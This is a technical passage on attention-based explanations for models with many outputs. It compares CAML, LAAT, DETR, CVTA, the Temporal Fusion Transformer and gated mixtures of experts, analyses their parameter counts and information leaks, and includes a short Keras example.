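Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a widely copied version of this design for hospital discharge summaries. Their network, CAML, decides for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes whether it applies to a patient's stay. A convolution turns every window of ten words into a vector $h_n$ of $d_c = 50$ numbers, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $H$ with one column for each of the $N$ positions in the text. Each code $\ell$ has a learned attention vector $u_\ell$, also of length 50:

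$$\alpha_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(H^{\top}u_\ell), \qquad v_\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_{\ell,n}\, h_n, \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(\beta_\ell^{\top} v_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The first formula gives the code's $N$ weights, and the second uses them to compute a summary of the document for that code alone. In the third, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every code has two learned vectors. The attention vector $u_\ell$ determines where the weight goes, and $\beta_\ell$ determines whether the text there raises or lowers the probability. A passage that rules out a disease could therefore have a large weight and still lower the code's probability.

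The attention vectors make up a small part of the network:

| Part of CAML | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 51,917 × 100 | 5,191,700 |
| Convolution | 10 × 100 × 50, plus 50 biases | 50,050 |
| Attention vectors $u_\ell$ | 8,922 × 50 | 446,100 |
| Output heads $\beta_\ell$, $b_\ell$ | 8,922 × 50, plus 8,922 biases | 455,022 |

The sum agrees with the 6.14 million parameters that Mullenbach and colleagues report. Their comparison network replaces attention with max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each feature in the document and so produces one vector for all codes. This network worked best with 500 features instead of 50, which brought it to 9.86 million parameters. Even so, its micro-averaged F1 was 0.419, compared with 0.539 for CAML.

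The weights take more memory than the parameters. A note of average length has 1,485 tokens, so CAML computes 8,922 × 1,485, or about 13.2 million, weights for it. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take 53 MB, and a training batch of 16 such notes needs about 850 MB for them. Someone who only wants explanations does not have to store them all, because each code's weights depend only on $H$ and that code's attention vector. They can save the 74,250 numbers in $H$ and recompute the weights for the codes of interest, which comes to about 24,000 weights for a note with about 16 codes. Mullenbach and colleagues extracted the most heavily weighted passages in this way and had a physician rate them.

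Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, changed both the encoder and the attention. Their network, LAAT, reads the text with a recurrent network in both directions, which gives 1,024 numbers per token, and passes them through another learned layer before scoring:

$$Z = \tanh(WH), \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(UZ), \qquad V = HA^{\top}$$

For the full set of 8,929 codes, $W$ is 512 × 1,024 and $U$ is 8,929 × 512. Together they have about 5.1 million parameters, more than eleven times as many as CAML's attention vectors. Each row of $A$ holds one code's weights, and the corresponding column of $V$ is that code's summary of the document. A single row can give weight to phrases that are far apart. For a code meaning a personal history of prostate cancer, Vu and colleagues want the network to find both the heading "past medical history" and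 the later words "prostate cancer".

They adapted an older design by Lin and colleagues that also computes several sets of weights but merges the results into one vector before classification. Once the results are merged, the sets no longer correspond to particular outputs, so per-output attention requires a separate path from each set of weights to its own output.

Whether LAAT's extra layer improves accuracy seems to depend on the encoder. On validation data, LAAT had a micro-averaged F1 of 58.1%, which fell to 43.8% when Vu and colleagues replaced its attention with CAML's. When they put LAAT's attention on top of CAML's convolution, the score was 52.9%, slightly below the 53.9% that CAML reached with its own simpler attention. This last comparison is rough because CAML's score comes from the test data.

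Rare labels are a weakness of this approach. In MIMIC-III, 60% of the codes occur fewer than ten times, so there is little data for learning their attention vectors, but the softmax still gives those codes a full set of weights. Schrempf and colleagues saw this effect when they trained without the few artificial sentences they had added for each label, such as "There is no [label]". The network with separate attention vectors then no longer picked out "congenital" in the sentence about the ventricles.

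Mullenbach and colleagues tried to improve predictions for rare codes by pulling $\beta_\ell$ towards a vector computed from the code's official description. This did not change the attention vector $u_\ell$, and accuracy fell on most measures. Chalkidis and colleagues tested a design by Rios and Kavuluru that builds the attention vector from the words in the label's name. For labels that never occurred in training, the share of correct labels among the top five rose from 0.029 to 0.438. For all labels, it fell from 0.766 to 0.718, so Chalkidis and colleagues suggest using the name-based vectors only for unseen labels.

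Labels can also share what they learn. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *LA-HCN*, object that separate attention for every label uses a lot of memory and learns poorly from few examples. They introduce a set of learned vectors called components. The network scores each word against each component in a matrix $S$, describes each label as a mixture of components in a matrix $\tilde{R}$, and combines the two:

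$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{R}S^{\top})$$

All the training documents contribute to the components, which helps the rare labels. But $A$ still has one row per label and one column per word, so the components don't reduce the number of weights. The labels' explanations also aren't independent, since two labels with the same mixture of components have exactly the same weights.

### A learned query for each output

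*Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) applies CAML's attention to the output of BERT, a pretrained Transformer, and calls the matrix of label vectors a query. The name fits because $u_\ell$ acts as a query, while $h_n$ serves as both key and value. Other designs use the Transformer's attention formula with separate queries, keys and values, and one query per output. For $M$ outputs, $N$ items and queries of length $d$, the query matrix is $M \times d$ and the key matrix is $N \times d$, so the weights form an $M \times N$ matrix with one row per output. With several attention heads and a batch of examples, the array of weights has the shape (batch, attention heads, $M$, $N$). All the outputs can share one final network because their queries distinguish them, and each extra output then adds only $d$ parameters.

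*Perceiver IO* (2021) produces outputs of any number and shape by giving each output element its own query, which can be written by hand, learned, or computed from the input. *Graph Perceiver IO* (2022), for example, uses one query to classify a whole graph and a set of queries to classify its nodes. The network first compresses the inputs into a much smaller array of latent vectors, by a factor of more than 300 according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), and the output queries attend to these vectors. An output's attention weights therefore have no entries for particular inputs. Multiplying the output-by-latent weights by the latent-by-input weights from the compression step gives a weight for each pair of output and input, but it leaves out everything the network does to the latent vectors in between.

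In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), the outputs are the objects in a photograph. The network, DETR, has a fixed number of learned object queries. A shared output network turns the result for each query into either a class and a bounding box or the answer "no object". Three properties complicate a table of its weights:

- The decoder has six layers with eight attention heads each, as *End-to-End Object Detection with Adaptive Clustering Transformer* (2020) describes, so every detected object has 48 rows of weights over the image.
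- The queries also attend to one another, so part of the image can affect a detection through another query.
- A query has no fixed meaning. During training, a matching algorithm assigns each real object to one query, a step that *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) credits with removing the need for hand-written post-processing. The same query may find a dog in one photograph and a car in the next, so a column needs the name of the detected object and not the number of the query.

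CVTA, the intensive-care network, is simpler in that each forecast variable's query attends directly to all the input variables. With 37 variables, it has 37 × 37 = 1,369 weights for the latest values and another 1,369 for the slopes. The queries for each of these two branches have only 4,736 parameters at a vector length of 128, the longest that Joshi and Hauskrecht tried. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of variables and reaches 154,449 per branch on their largest data set, which has 393 variables.

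For the branch that handles the latest values, their ninth equation defines the query, key and value of variable $f$ as

$$q^{(f)} = E^{\top}c^{(f)}, \qquad k^{(f)} = e_{\delta}^{(f)} + e_{m}^{(f)}, \qquad v^{(f)} = e_{x}^{(f)} + e_{m}^{(f)}$$

The vector $c^{(f)}$ only selects the variable's row from a learned matrix $E$. The other terms are vectors that the network computes from the elapsed time ($e_\delta$), the flag for whether a measurement exists ($e_m$) and the measured value ($e_x$). Since $e_x$ occurs only in $v$, the weights, including the bicarbonate weight in the lactate forecast, do not depend on how high a reading is. The slope branch likewise uses the slope only in its value vectors.

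This makes CVTA's weights easier to analyse but less informative about a particular patient. The gradient with respect to a measured value has no term that passes through the attention scores, and holding the weights fixed while that value changes introduces no error. But the weights cannot show that an abnormal reading drew more attention than a normal one would have. Showing that would require adding $e_x$ to the keys.

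The elapsed time in the keys also includes the time until the forecast, so the same patient has different weights for forecasts one hour and six hours ahead. A table of CVTA weights therefore has to give the forecast horizon it describes.

Joshi and Hauskrecht's retraining experiments on Physionet indicate roughly how much the separate weights contribute. When they set all elapsed times to zero, so that the weights could depend only on the flags and the time until the forecast, the squared error rose by 6.6%. When they allowed each forecast to attend only to its own variable, which removed every cell linking one variable to a different one, the error rose by 5.3%. In both experiments the networks could adapt during training, whereas the erasure test in the same paper alters the weights of a trained network.

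### Gating the features for each output

The designs so far take a weighted average over items such as words or variables. If the input is a single list of features, a network can instead multiply each feature by a weight and keep the results separate, which is called gating. *MAIL* (Ribeiro, 2025), a post on a developer website, proposes a gating layer for networks with several inputs and outputs. The post describes only hypothetical experiments and expected results, and its code trains on random numbers, so it offers no evidence that the layer predicts well or that its weights reflect how much each feature influences an output. It is still a useful example because the idea is simple and the code contains a common mistake.

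In Ribeiro's example, input A has 128 numbers and input B has 64. Ordinary dense layers reduce them to 64 and 32, and the new layer joins these into a vector $x$ of 96 features. For each output $j$ it then computes

$$s_j = \tanh(W_j x + p_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \mathrm{softmax}(G_j s_j + r_j), \qquad \hat{y}_j = O_j(\alpha_j \odot x) + c_j$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The formula in the post has one dense layer before the softmax, but the code has two.) Since the 96 weights sum to one, their average is about 0.01, and the coefficients in $O_j$ have to be large to compensate. Written out, each output is a sum of weight times coefficient times feature, plus a constant. The toy network in the previous section had the same form, and there the ranking by weight was the reverse of the ranking by contribution.

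Each of the layer's outputs is a group of numbers that share one set of weights. The first output in the example consists of ten regression values, and explaining them separately requires declaring them as ten outputs. The weights apply to the 96 internal features, and each of the 64 features from input A can depend on all 128 of A's original numbers. Adding up the weights on those 64 features gives a total for input A, but that total depends on how many features A has. If all the weights were equal, A would have two thirds of the total because it has two thirds of the features.

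Gating gives each output its own small network for computing weights, so the number of parameters grows with the number of outputs. Each network here has 12,448 parameters, for a total of 37,344 with three outputs. Covering CAML's 8,922 codes would take 111 million parameters.

### Returning the weights from the model

Ribeiro's layer saves its weights in a Python attribute, `learned_attention_weights`, every time it runs. The layer is built in Keras, which normally compiles the training step into a graph. During compilation the layer's code runs on symbolic placeholders, so the attribute can end up holding a placeholder instead of numbers. If the user turns compilation off, each batch's weights overwrite those of the previous batch. The example trains on 100 records in batches of 32, so only the weights for the last four records would remain, and the user would not know which four because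 Keras shuffles the records by default.

Ribeiro notes in the code that it would be better to return the weights from the layer. This version does so:

```python
import keras
from keras import layers, ops

class PerOutputGate(layers.Layer):
    def __init__(self, n_features, out_dims, hidden=64, **kwargs):
        super().__init__(**kwargs)
        self.score = [layers.Dense(hidden, activation="tanh") for _ in out_dims]
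        self.gate = [layers.Dense(n_features, activation="softmax") for _ in out_dims]
        self.head = [layers.Dense(d) for d in out_dims]

    def call(self, x):
        weights = [g(s(x)) for s, g in zip(self.score, self.gate)]
        outputs = [h(x * w) for h, w in zip(self.head, weights)]
        return outputs, ops.stack(weights, axis=1)  # (batch, outputs, features)

a = keras.Input((128,))
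b = keras.Input((64,))
x = layers.Concatenate()([layers.Dense(64, activation="relu")(a),
                          layers.Dense(32, activation="relu")(b)])
outputs, weights = PerOutputGate(96, [10, 1, 5])(x)

model = keras.Model([a, b], [*outputs])               # for training
explainer = keras.Model([a, b], [*outputs, weights])  # for explanations
```

The two models share their layers, so training `model` also trains `explainer`. For 500 records, `explainer.predict` returns the three outputs and an array of weights with shape (500, 3, 96). The weights come from the same forward pass as the predictions and are in the same order as the records, so each prediction can be matched to its weights by index.

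Some libraries do not return the weights of their attention layers. The documentation of BaseAttentive, a forecasting library, works around this with a script that temporarily replaces Keras's attention function with one that also records the weights, runs the model once, and restores the original. The script then identifies the recorded arrays by their shapes. This is fragile because three of the four arrays have the same shape, (32, 4, 24, 24), so shape alone cannot match them to their layers. The script also stores each array under its layer's name, so if a layer ran twice, the second set of weights would overwrite the first. If a layer already has an option to return its weights, as Keras's own attention layer does, it is safer to build that option into the model.

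### Variable selection in the Temporal Fusion Transformer

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) introduced a network whose weights cover variables explicitly. It forecasts a series several steps ahead from three types of input: static ones such as a patient's sex, past measurements, and inputs with known future values, such as the day of the week. Each type has its own variable selection network. At time step $t$, the one for past inputs computes

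$$w_t = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\mathrm{GRN}(\Xi_t, c_s)\bigr), \qquad \tilde{\xi}_t = \sum_j w_t^{(j)}\, \tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$$

Here $\Xi_t$ contains the vectors of all the past variables at that step, $c_s$ summarises the static inputs, and GRN is a small network with a gate that lets it skip unneeded processing. The sum combines the processed vectors $\tilde{\xi}_t^{(j)}$ of the individual variables. According to *Interpretable mixture of experts for time series prediction* (2024), the selected past inputs then go to a recurrent encoder and the future inputs to a recurrent decoder. An attention layer over time steps follows.

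That attention layer has several attention heads, but they all use the same values, so the average of their weights is exactly what multiplies those values. *Quantum Temporal Fusion Transformer* (2025) restates this construction under its original name, interpretable multi-head attention. With $T$ past steps and $H$ forecast steps, the network has four sets of weights:

| Weights | Shape per example | Separate for each forecast step? | Separate for each target or quantile? |
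|---|---|---|---|
| Static variable selection | static variables | No | No |
| Past variable selection | $T$ × past variables | No | No |
| Future variable selection | $H$ × future variables | Yes, at the point of selection | No |
| Attention over time | $H$ × ($T + H$) | Yes, but over time steps | No |

A quantile forecast predicts the level that the true value will stay below a given share of the time, such as nine times out of ten. Training minimises the average loss over all the quantiles and the whole forecast period, as *A Temporal Fusion Transformer for Long-term Explainable Prediction of Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2022) describes. The same past selection weights therefore serve every output. They can show that a variable had a large weight 12 hours ago, but not whether it mattered more for the next hour or for tomorrow. This is also why He and Chiang's version for five vital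 signs has only one ranking of inputs.

Even the future selection weights are only partly specific to one output. The weights for step 5 apply to the future inputs at step 5, but the recurrent decoder carries that information to step 6 and later steps.

The BaseAttentive documentation includes a test of selection weights on artificial data. A known formula generates a building's energy demand from its floor area, the forecast temperature, the working hours and, to a small extent, the latest humidity. Among the static inputs, floor area had a weight of 0.965, which matches the formula. Among the six past inputs, wind speed had the largest weight, 0.487, although it is not in the formula, while humidity had a weight of 0.456.

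The design of the data explains at least part of this. Differences in humidity change demand by about 0.025 from one example to the next, much less than the random noise of 0.15 in the formula. The past readings of the other five variables add nothing to what the static and future inputs provide. Past inputs could therefore barely improve the forecast, but the softmax still has to give them weights that sum to one. The 0.487 on wind speed is its share of the weight within a group of inputs that may have hardly affected the forecast.

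A designer could give every target its own past selection network, but the selected inputs go into the recurrent encoder, so separate selections for 40 targets would require running the encoder 40 times. CAML and DETR run the encoder only once and attend to its output, but by then the encoder may have mixed information from different inputs.

### Choosing a design

The designs differ most in how many weights they compute and what adding another output requires. In this table, $M$ is the number of outputs and $N$ is the number of items.

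| Design | What each weight covers | Weights per example | Attention parameters per extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label vectors, as in CAML | A ten-word window | $M \times N$ | 50 |
| Label vectors, as in LAAT | A token in context | $M \times N$ | 512 |
| Output queries, as in CVTA | A variable | $2 \times M \times N$ | Up to 256 |
| Output queries, as in DETR | A position in an image | $48 \times M \times N$ | One query vector |
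| Feature gating, as in MAIL | An internal feature | $M \times N$ | 12,448 in the example |
| Variable selection, as in the Temporal Fusion Transformer | A variable at one time step | One shared set | None |

For thousands of outputs, label vectors are the practical choice. Using DETR's decoder for CAML's 8,922 codes would produce 636 million weights over the text of an average-length note, which occupy about 2.5 GB. Attention between queries would add 80 million weights per attention head in every layer. CAML computes each code's weights independently, so a program can process the codes in blocks when memory is short. If many labels are rare, attention vectors built from the label names or from shared components are worth testing.

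Long documents worsen the memory problem because the number of weights grows with the length of the text. *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification* (du Toit and Dunaiski, 2025) describes a network called HiLAT that splits a document into chunks. Each label has one set of weights over the tokens in a chunk and another over the chunks, so the table needs a rule for combining the two. In their own experiments, du Toit and Dunaiski put label vectors on top of a BERT model with fixed parameters. Fixing the parameters saves memory, but this approach consistently did worse than recent methods that continue to train the language model.

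With a few dozen outputs, memory hardly matters, and the designer can choose a method based on the type of input. If the inputs are a fixed list of variables, queries over variables, as in CVTA, give one weight for each input-output pair in each branch, though the designer should check what the keys contain. Gating is easy to add to an existing network when there are few outputs and the features are still the original ones. Queries also suit images and tasks where the number of outputs varies between examples. The Temporal Fusion Transformer is a reasonable choice when the user wants to know which past hours mattered for each forecast step, or which variables had large weights overall, but it does not provide a separate set of past-variable weights for each target.

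## Keeping inputs separate so that a weight can be traced to its source

When each output has its own attention weights, it is clear which output a weight belongs to. But the weight can be read as information about one input only if the attended item contains only that input and the input has no other route to the output. Most networks fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Some designs try to meet them by giving each input its own sub-network, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

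### Three leaks and how to check for them

In a Transformer encoder, every layer adds information from other positions to each position's vector, so a later weight on position 3 applies to a mixture of inputs. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, point out that many visualisations present attention between such mixtures as attention between words. They measured mixing in BERT with the gradients of each hidden vector $h_n$ with respect to each input vector $x_i$. Input $i$'s share of the total is

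$$m_{in} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_n / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_n / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

Without mixing, a position's own input has a share of 1 and every other input has a share of 0. In BERT, the token's own share fell steadily with depth but usually remained the largest. Most of the context came from nearby words.

A simpler check is to change one input group and see whether the vectors at other positions change. Mixing within a group doesn't prevent a weight from being traced to that group. For example, if an encoder processes each section of a document separately, the weights on sections are traceable even though the words inside each section mix. Ribeiro's MAIL likewise uses separate input layers to keep input A apart from input B.

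A bypass path takes an input to the output without passing through the attention weights, like the last observed value that CVTA adds to its forecast. Transformers have such a path around every attention layer, a skip connection that adds the layer's input to its result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the result of each attention block exactly into a part from the position's own vector and a part from the other positions. They then compared the lengths of the two parts:

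$$r_n = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other positions} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from position } n \rVert}$$

Based on attention weights alone, an average of 97.1% of each position's output in BERT-base comes from other positions. Also accounting for the lengths of the vectors that the weights multiply lowers this estimate to 85.2%. Adding the skip connection lowers it to 22.3%, and adding the normalisation step that follows lowers it to 18.8%.

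This ratio can be consistent with the strong mixing that Brunner and colleagues found, because it covers a single block and BERT-base has twelve. If every block kept 81% of a position's own information and the shares simply multiplied, about 8% would remain at the end. This crude calculation shows how small amounts of mixing add up. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, another measure for the whole encoder block, which sets one token's value vector to zero and records how far the other tokens' vectors move.

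A skip connection inside the encoder helps keep each position close to its own input. One around the layer whose weights go into the table lets input data bypass those weights, unless it carries only a learned output query, which is the same for every patient. To check for a bypass, one can replace the attention layer's result with its average over the data and run the rest of the network unchanged. Any remaining variation in the output between patients comes from input data that bypassed the weights.

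The third leak is between outputs, in networks such as DETR whose output queries attend to one another. Suppose query A has a weight of 0.9 on input 1, while query B has a weight of 0.4 on query A and none on input 1. If the layers only take weighted averages, input 1 still enters B's result with a factor of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, even though B's direct weight on it is zero. Hiding input 1 from query A alone shows whether output B depends on it through A. CAML doesn't have this leak, because its medical codes exchange no information after the encoder.

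### One expert for each input

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2019), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, designed a network that separates the inputs from the start. A mixture of experts is a network in which a gate computes weights for combining the results of several sub-networks, called experts. Here each of the $p$ input groups has its own expert. Expert $i$ receives only $x_i$ and returns a hidden vector $h_i$ and a value $c_i$. The network joins all of these into one long vector and computes the weights from it:

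$$h_{\text{all}} = (h_1, c_1, \dots, h_p, c_p), \qquad u_i = \phi(W_i h_{\text{all}} + b_i)$$

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u_i^{\top} s_i)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k^{\top} s_k)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i a_i c_i$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function and $s_i$ is a learned vector for expert $i$. Each expert has its own gate with its own $W_i$ and $b_i$, and no skip connection bypasses the weights.

Schwab and colleagues recognised that this structure alone gives the network no reason to learn weights that match importance. They therefore added a training objective based on Granger causality, a 1969 definition under which one variable causes another if it improves predictions beyond all the other available information. Alongside the main network they train $p + 1$ auxiliary predictors. One receives the hidden vectors of all the experts, and each of the others receives all but one. The drop in error from including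 input $i$ then gives a target for its weight:

$$\Delta_i = \ell\bigl(y, P_{-i}(h \setminus h_i)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(y, P(h)\bigr), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_k \Delta_k}$$

For example, suppose the error is 0.2 with three inputs, 0.5 without input 1, 0.3 without input 2 and still 0.2 without input 3. The drops are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the target weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The full loss combines prediction error with the distance $D$ between targets and weights, averaged over the training samples:

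$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{main}} + \alpha\, \overline{D(\omega, a)}$$

They suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence requires non-negative targets, but an input can make an individual prediction worse, which produces a negative drop in error. An implementation has to handle these drops, for example by setting them to zero. Two inputs with the same information both receive targets near zero, as with any error reduction measured one input at a time.

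The targets describe the auxiliary predictors, not the main network. The main network could use an input less than those predictors do, and the loss would still raise that input's weight.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Schwab and colleagues trained a network to distinguish eights from threes in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels of 100 images of eights, masked the top 10% in each image and measured how far the prediction moved towards three. They compared attention weights with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input. Both methods run a model many times on altered inputs. Masking pixels by attention weight moved the prediction about as far as masking them by SHAP score. Computing the explanations took 3 seconds of processor time with attention weights, 982 with SHAP and 2,063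 with LIME. SHAP and LIME each used 10,000 altered samples, and using fewer would have narrowed the gap. The 3 seconds do not include training.

Schwab and colleagues also tested whether the Granger-causal loss predicts the quality of the explanations. Four networks had losses of 1.28, 2.49, 3.86 and 10.83 on test data, and those with lower losses showed larger changes in the prediction after masking. If this held generally, one could estimate the quality of a network's weights from held-out data, but the evidence is limited to four networks on one task. The networks also differed in how well trained they were, because they stopped training the middle two after ten rounds to obtain intermediate losses.

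A second task was to forecast monthly demand for prescription items in England from six input groups, including past demand, weather and online searches. The Granger-causal loss, which trains the weights to match their targets, raised the $r^2$ between weights and targets from 0.19 to 0.84.

In a third experiment, the network classified five types of cancer from the activity of 100 genes in 801 people. Published studies supported all ten of the genes with the highest average weights when training included the loss, but only two of the ten when it didn't. This agreement is evidence that the weights are plausible, but published studies also supported all ten of the top genes from random forests, a much older method.

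### What passes through the gates

Schwab and colleagues state that with one expert per input "there can not be any information leakage across features". This is true of the experts, but every gate receives $h_{\text{all}}$, which contains information from all the inputs.

An invented network shows what can go wrong. Expert 1 always returns $c_1 = 1$, expert 2 always returns $c_2 = -1$ and expert 3 returns 0. Their gate scores are $x_3$, $-x_3$ and $-10$, respectively.

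| Input 3 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00001 | 0.762 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.00001 | −0.762 |

Input 3 alone determines the output but has almost no weight. Inputs 1 and 2 have no effect and share nearly all of it.

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general result for a related design. For any bounded continuous functions $u$ and $v$, an input $x_i$ can have two experts that return $Cu(x_i)$ and $-Cu(x_i)$, where the constant $C$ is greater than $|v|$ everywhere. A softmax gate that receives $x_j$ can then make their weighted sum equal $u(x_i)v(x_j)$, so the part of the prediction labelled "input $i$" depends just as much on input $j$.

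*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in methods that train one network to select important features and another to predict from the selection. One of them, L2X, classified MNIST digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single selected pixel. The selector, which received the whole image, classified the digit and encoded the class in its choice of pixel. The paper proves that if the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution for such methods selects at most one feature.

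Something similar may have happened in the cancer experiment. Without the Granger-causal loss, the network put all the weight on one gene for each cancer type, five genes in total, and still misclassified only 4.86% of people. Schwab and colleagues call this a collapse of the weights. One would also expect this result if the gates, which receive all 100 genes, identified the cancer type and then selected an expert whose output stood for that type.

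The Granger-causal loss discourages this kind of encoding. In the invented network, removing input 3 would raise the auxiliary error, so the loss would pull weight 3 towards 1 and force the prediction to go through expert 3. But training balances this penalty against accuracy, so some information could still leak.

Jethani and colleagues describe a second failure, in which the explanation omits an input that only determines which other inputs matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Cardiac imaging may be the best predictor of death when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be the best when it is normal. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two without including it in the explanation. The Granger-causal loss would give troponin some weight, because removing it raises the error. But troponin's own expert might contribute almost nothing to the sum,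 so the weight would describe an effect that passes through the gates.

The two routes can be measured separately. Let $a'_i$ and $c'_i$ be the values after replacing input $j$. Since only expert $j$ receives that input, the change in the output splits exactly:

$$\hat{y} - \hat{y}' = \underbrace{a_j (c_j - c'_j)}_{\text{through expert } j} + \underbrace{\sum_i (a_i - a'_i)\, c'_i}_{\text{through the gates}}$$

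Both terms can be calculated from the same two runs used in an ordinary removal test. In the invented network, the first term is zero for input 3. If the second term is large for many inputs, the weights do not identify the sources of the prediction.

Another check is to train a separate classifier on the weights alone. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, tried this with several methods that mask parts of an image. The classifier did no better than chance (0.1%) on masks from their own method, but it reached 13.4% and 10.7% accuracy on masks from two others. A high score suggests encoding but doesn't prove it, because different inputs may really matter for different classes.

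### Sub-networks restricted to chosen inputs

In *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, Afchar and Hennequin (2020) restrict the gates as well as the experts. The designer divides the features into groups and chooses subsets of groups that would make sense as explanations, such as "listening behaviour" or "listening behaviour and musical features". Each subset $S_i$ has a sub-network that receives only the features in that subset.

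All the sub-networks fit inside one large network whose weight matrices contain blocks of zeros. A sub-network may use another's hidden features only if the other's inputs are a subset of its own. Gradients do not flow back through these links during training, because otherwise the smaller sub-network would learn from the larger one's errors. In a Transformer, the designer divides the attention heads among the subsets and masks the matrices in the same way.

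For a yes-or-no prediction, each sub-network returns a number $F_i$ between −1 and 1. The sign gives the answer, and the absolute value $g_i = |F_i|$ serves as a measure of confidence. The selection weight of subset $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = g_i \prod_{k:\, S_k \subset S_i} (1 - g_k)$$

A confident sub-network therefore reduces the weight of every larger one that contains its inputs. Suppose the sub-network for input 1 returns 0.9, the one for input 2 returns −0.2 and the one for both returns 0.95. The selection weights are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.076. The combined sub-network is the most confident but has the smallest weight, because input 1 alone was nearly sufficient.

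Each $\alpha_i$ depends only on the inputs in $S_i$, which removes the leak through the gates in Schwab and colleagues' design. A small leak remains because computing the final prediction involves dividing by the sum of all the selection weights, so a subset's share of the prediction can change when an input outside the subset changes. Reporting $\alpha_i$ before the division avoids this.

Afchar and Hennequin first tested the method on artificial data with two inputs and eight clusters of points. One input was enough to classify the four central clusters, while the four outer ones required both. The network classified nearly all the points correctly and assigned the clusters to the sub-networks as intended. This is their only test in which the correct attributions were known.

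They then used the network to predict which songs users of Spotify and Deezer would skip in the second half of a listening session. The network received data from the first half and data about the songs in the second half, but not the user's actions in the second half. It had eight input subsets for Spotify and ten for Deezer. On both services, the subset containing only the user's earlier actions had the largest average weight. This attribution is believable, because repeating the user's last action was right for 74.2% of the first songs in the second half on Spotify. The subsets that described the songs but not the earlier skips accounted for about a quarter of predictions on Spotify. In one Deezer session, a Malaysian pop song appeared among rock songs, and the weight shifted to a subset with musical data.

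The selection rule favours small subsets, so part of the large share for earlier actions comes from the design. The weights also measure something different from a removal test. A high weight means that a subset was enough for a confident prediction, but removing it might change little if another subset was also enough.

### Extending the designs to several outputs

Both designs produce one set of weights per decision. Schwab and colleagues reduced the digit task to two classes for this reason, and Afchar and Hennequin left outputs with more than two classes for future work. The extension below is derived from their equations, but neither paper tested it.

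For $M$ outputs, expert $i$ returns a separate value $c_{ij}$ for each output $j$, and each output has its own weights:

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_i a_{ij} c_{ij}, \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{\max(\Delta_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(\Delta_{kj}, 0)}$$

$$L = (1 - \alpha) \sum_j \frac{\ell_j}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_j D(\omega_{\cdot j}, a_{\cdot j})$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is how much including input $i$ lowers the error of output $j$. The units of the outputs cancel in $\omega_{ij}$, but the prediction losses $\ell_j$ need a scale $\sigma_j$ for each output so that no single loss dominates. If no input lowers the error of an output for some record, training can skip that column of targets.

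For 37 input groups, as in the intensive-care example, the counts are:

| Part | 1 output | 37 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the experts | 37 | 1,369 |
| Gates | 37 | 1,369 |
| Auxiliary predictors | 38 | 38 with 37 outputs each, or 1,406 separate ones |

The auxiliary predictors are needed only during training, but the gates are still needed afterwards. If the hidden vectors and the gates' hidden layers have 16 numbers each, and the gates for output $j$ receive only the values $c_{ij}$ for that output, one gate has 10,096 parameters and all the gates together have 13.8 million. Letting the 37 gates of each output share a hidden layer reduces the total to about 395,000, close to the 374,000 in the single-output version. Schwab and colleagues keep the gates separate to prevent leakage, but every gate already receives all the inputs, so sharing a hidden layer would not create any new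 leakage.

Masked networks are easier to extend. Each sub-network needs one output unit per prediction, and the selection rule applies to each output separately:

$$\alpha_{ij} = g_{ij} \prod_{k:\, S_k \subset S_i} (1 - g_{kj})$$

With eight subsets of inputs and 37 yes-or-no outputs, the network needs 296 output units and no separate gates. Numerical forecasts have no built-in measure of confidence, so each would need a second unit to provide one, for a total of 592. The number of subsets is a harder problem, because covering 37 single inputs, all 666 pairs and the full set would take 704 sub-networks. The rows of the resulting table would also be subsets, and a weight on a pair does not show how much each input in the pair matters.

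A less demanding option keeps the Granger-causal target but drops the special architecture. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a separate network to predict how much each input lowers the error of an existing model. Computing the targets for $N$ records with $p$ input groups takes $N(p + 1)$ runs of that model, or 380,000 runs for 10,000 records and 37 groups. The method combines the errors of all outputs into one loss. Since each run produces every output, keeping the errors separate would give targets for the whole input-by-output table without extra runs. These targets would also describe the model in use instead of auxiliary predictors.

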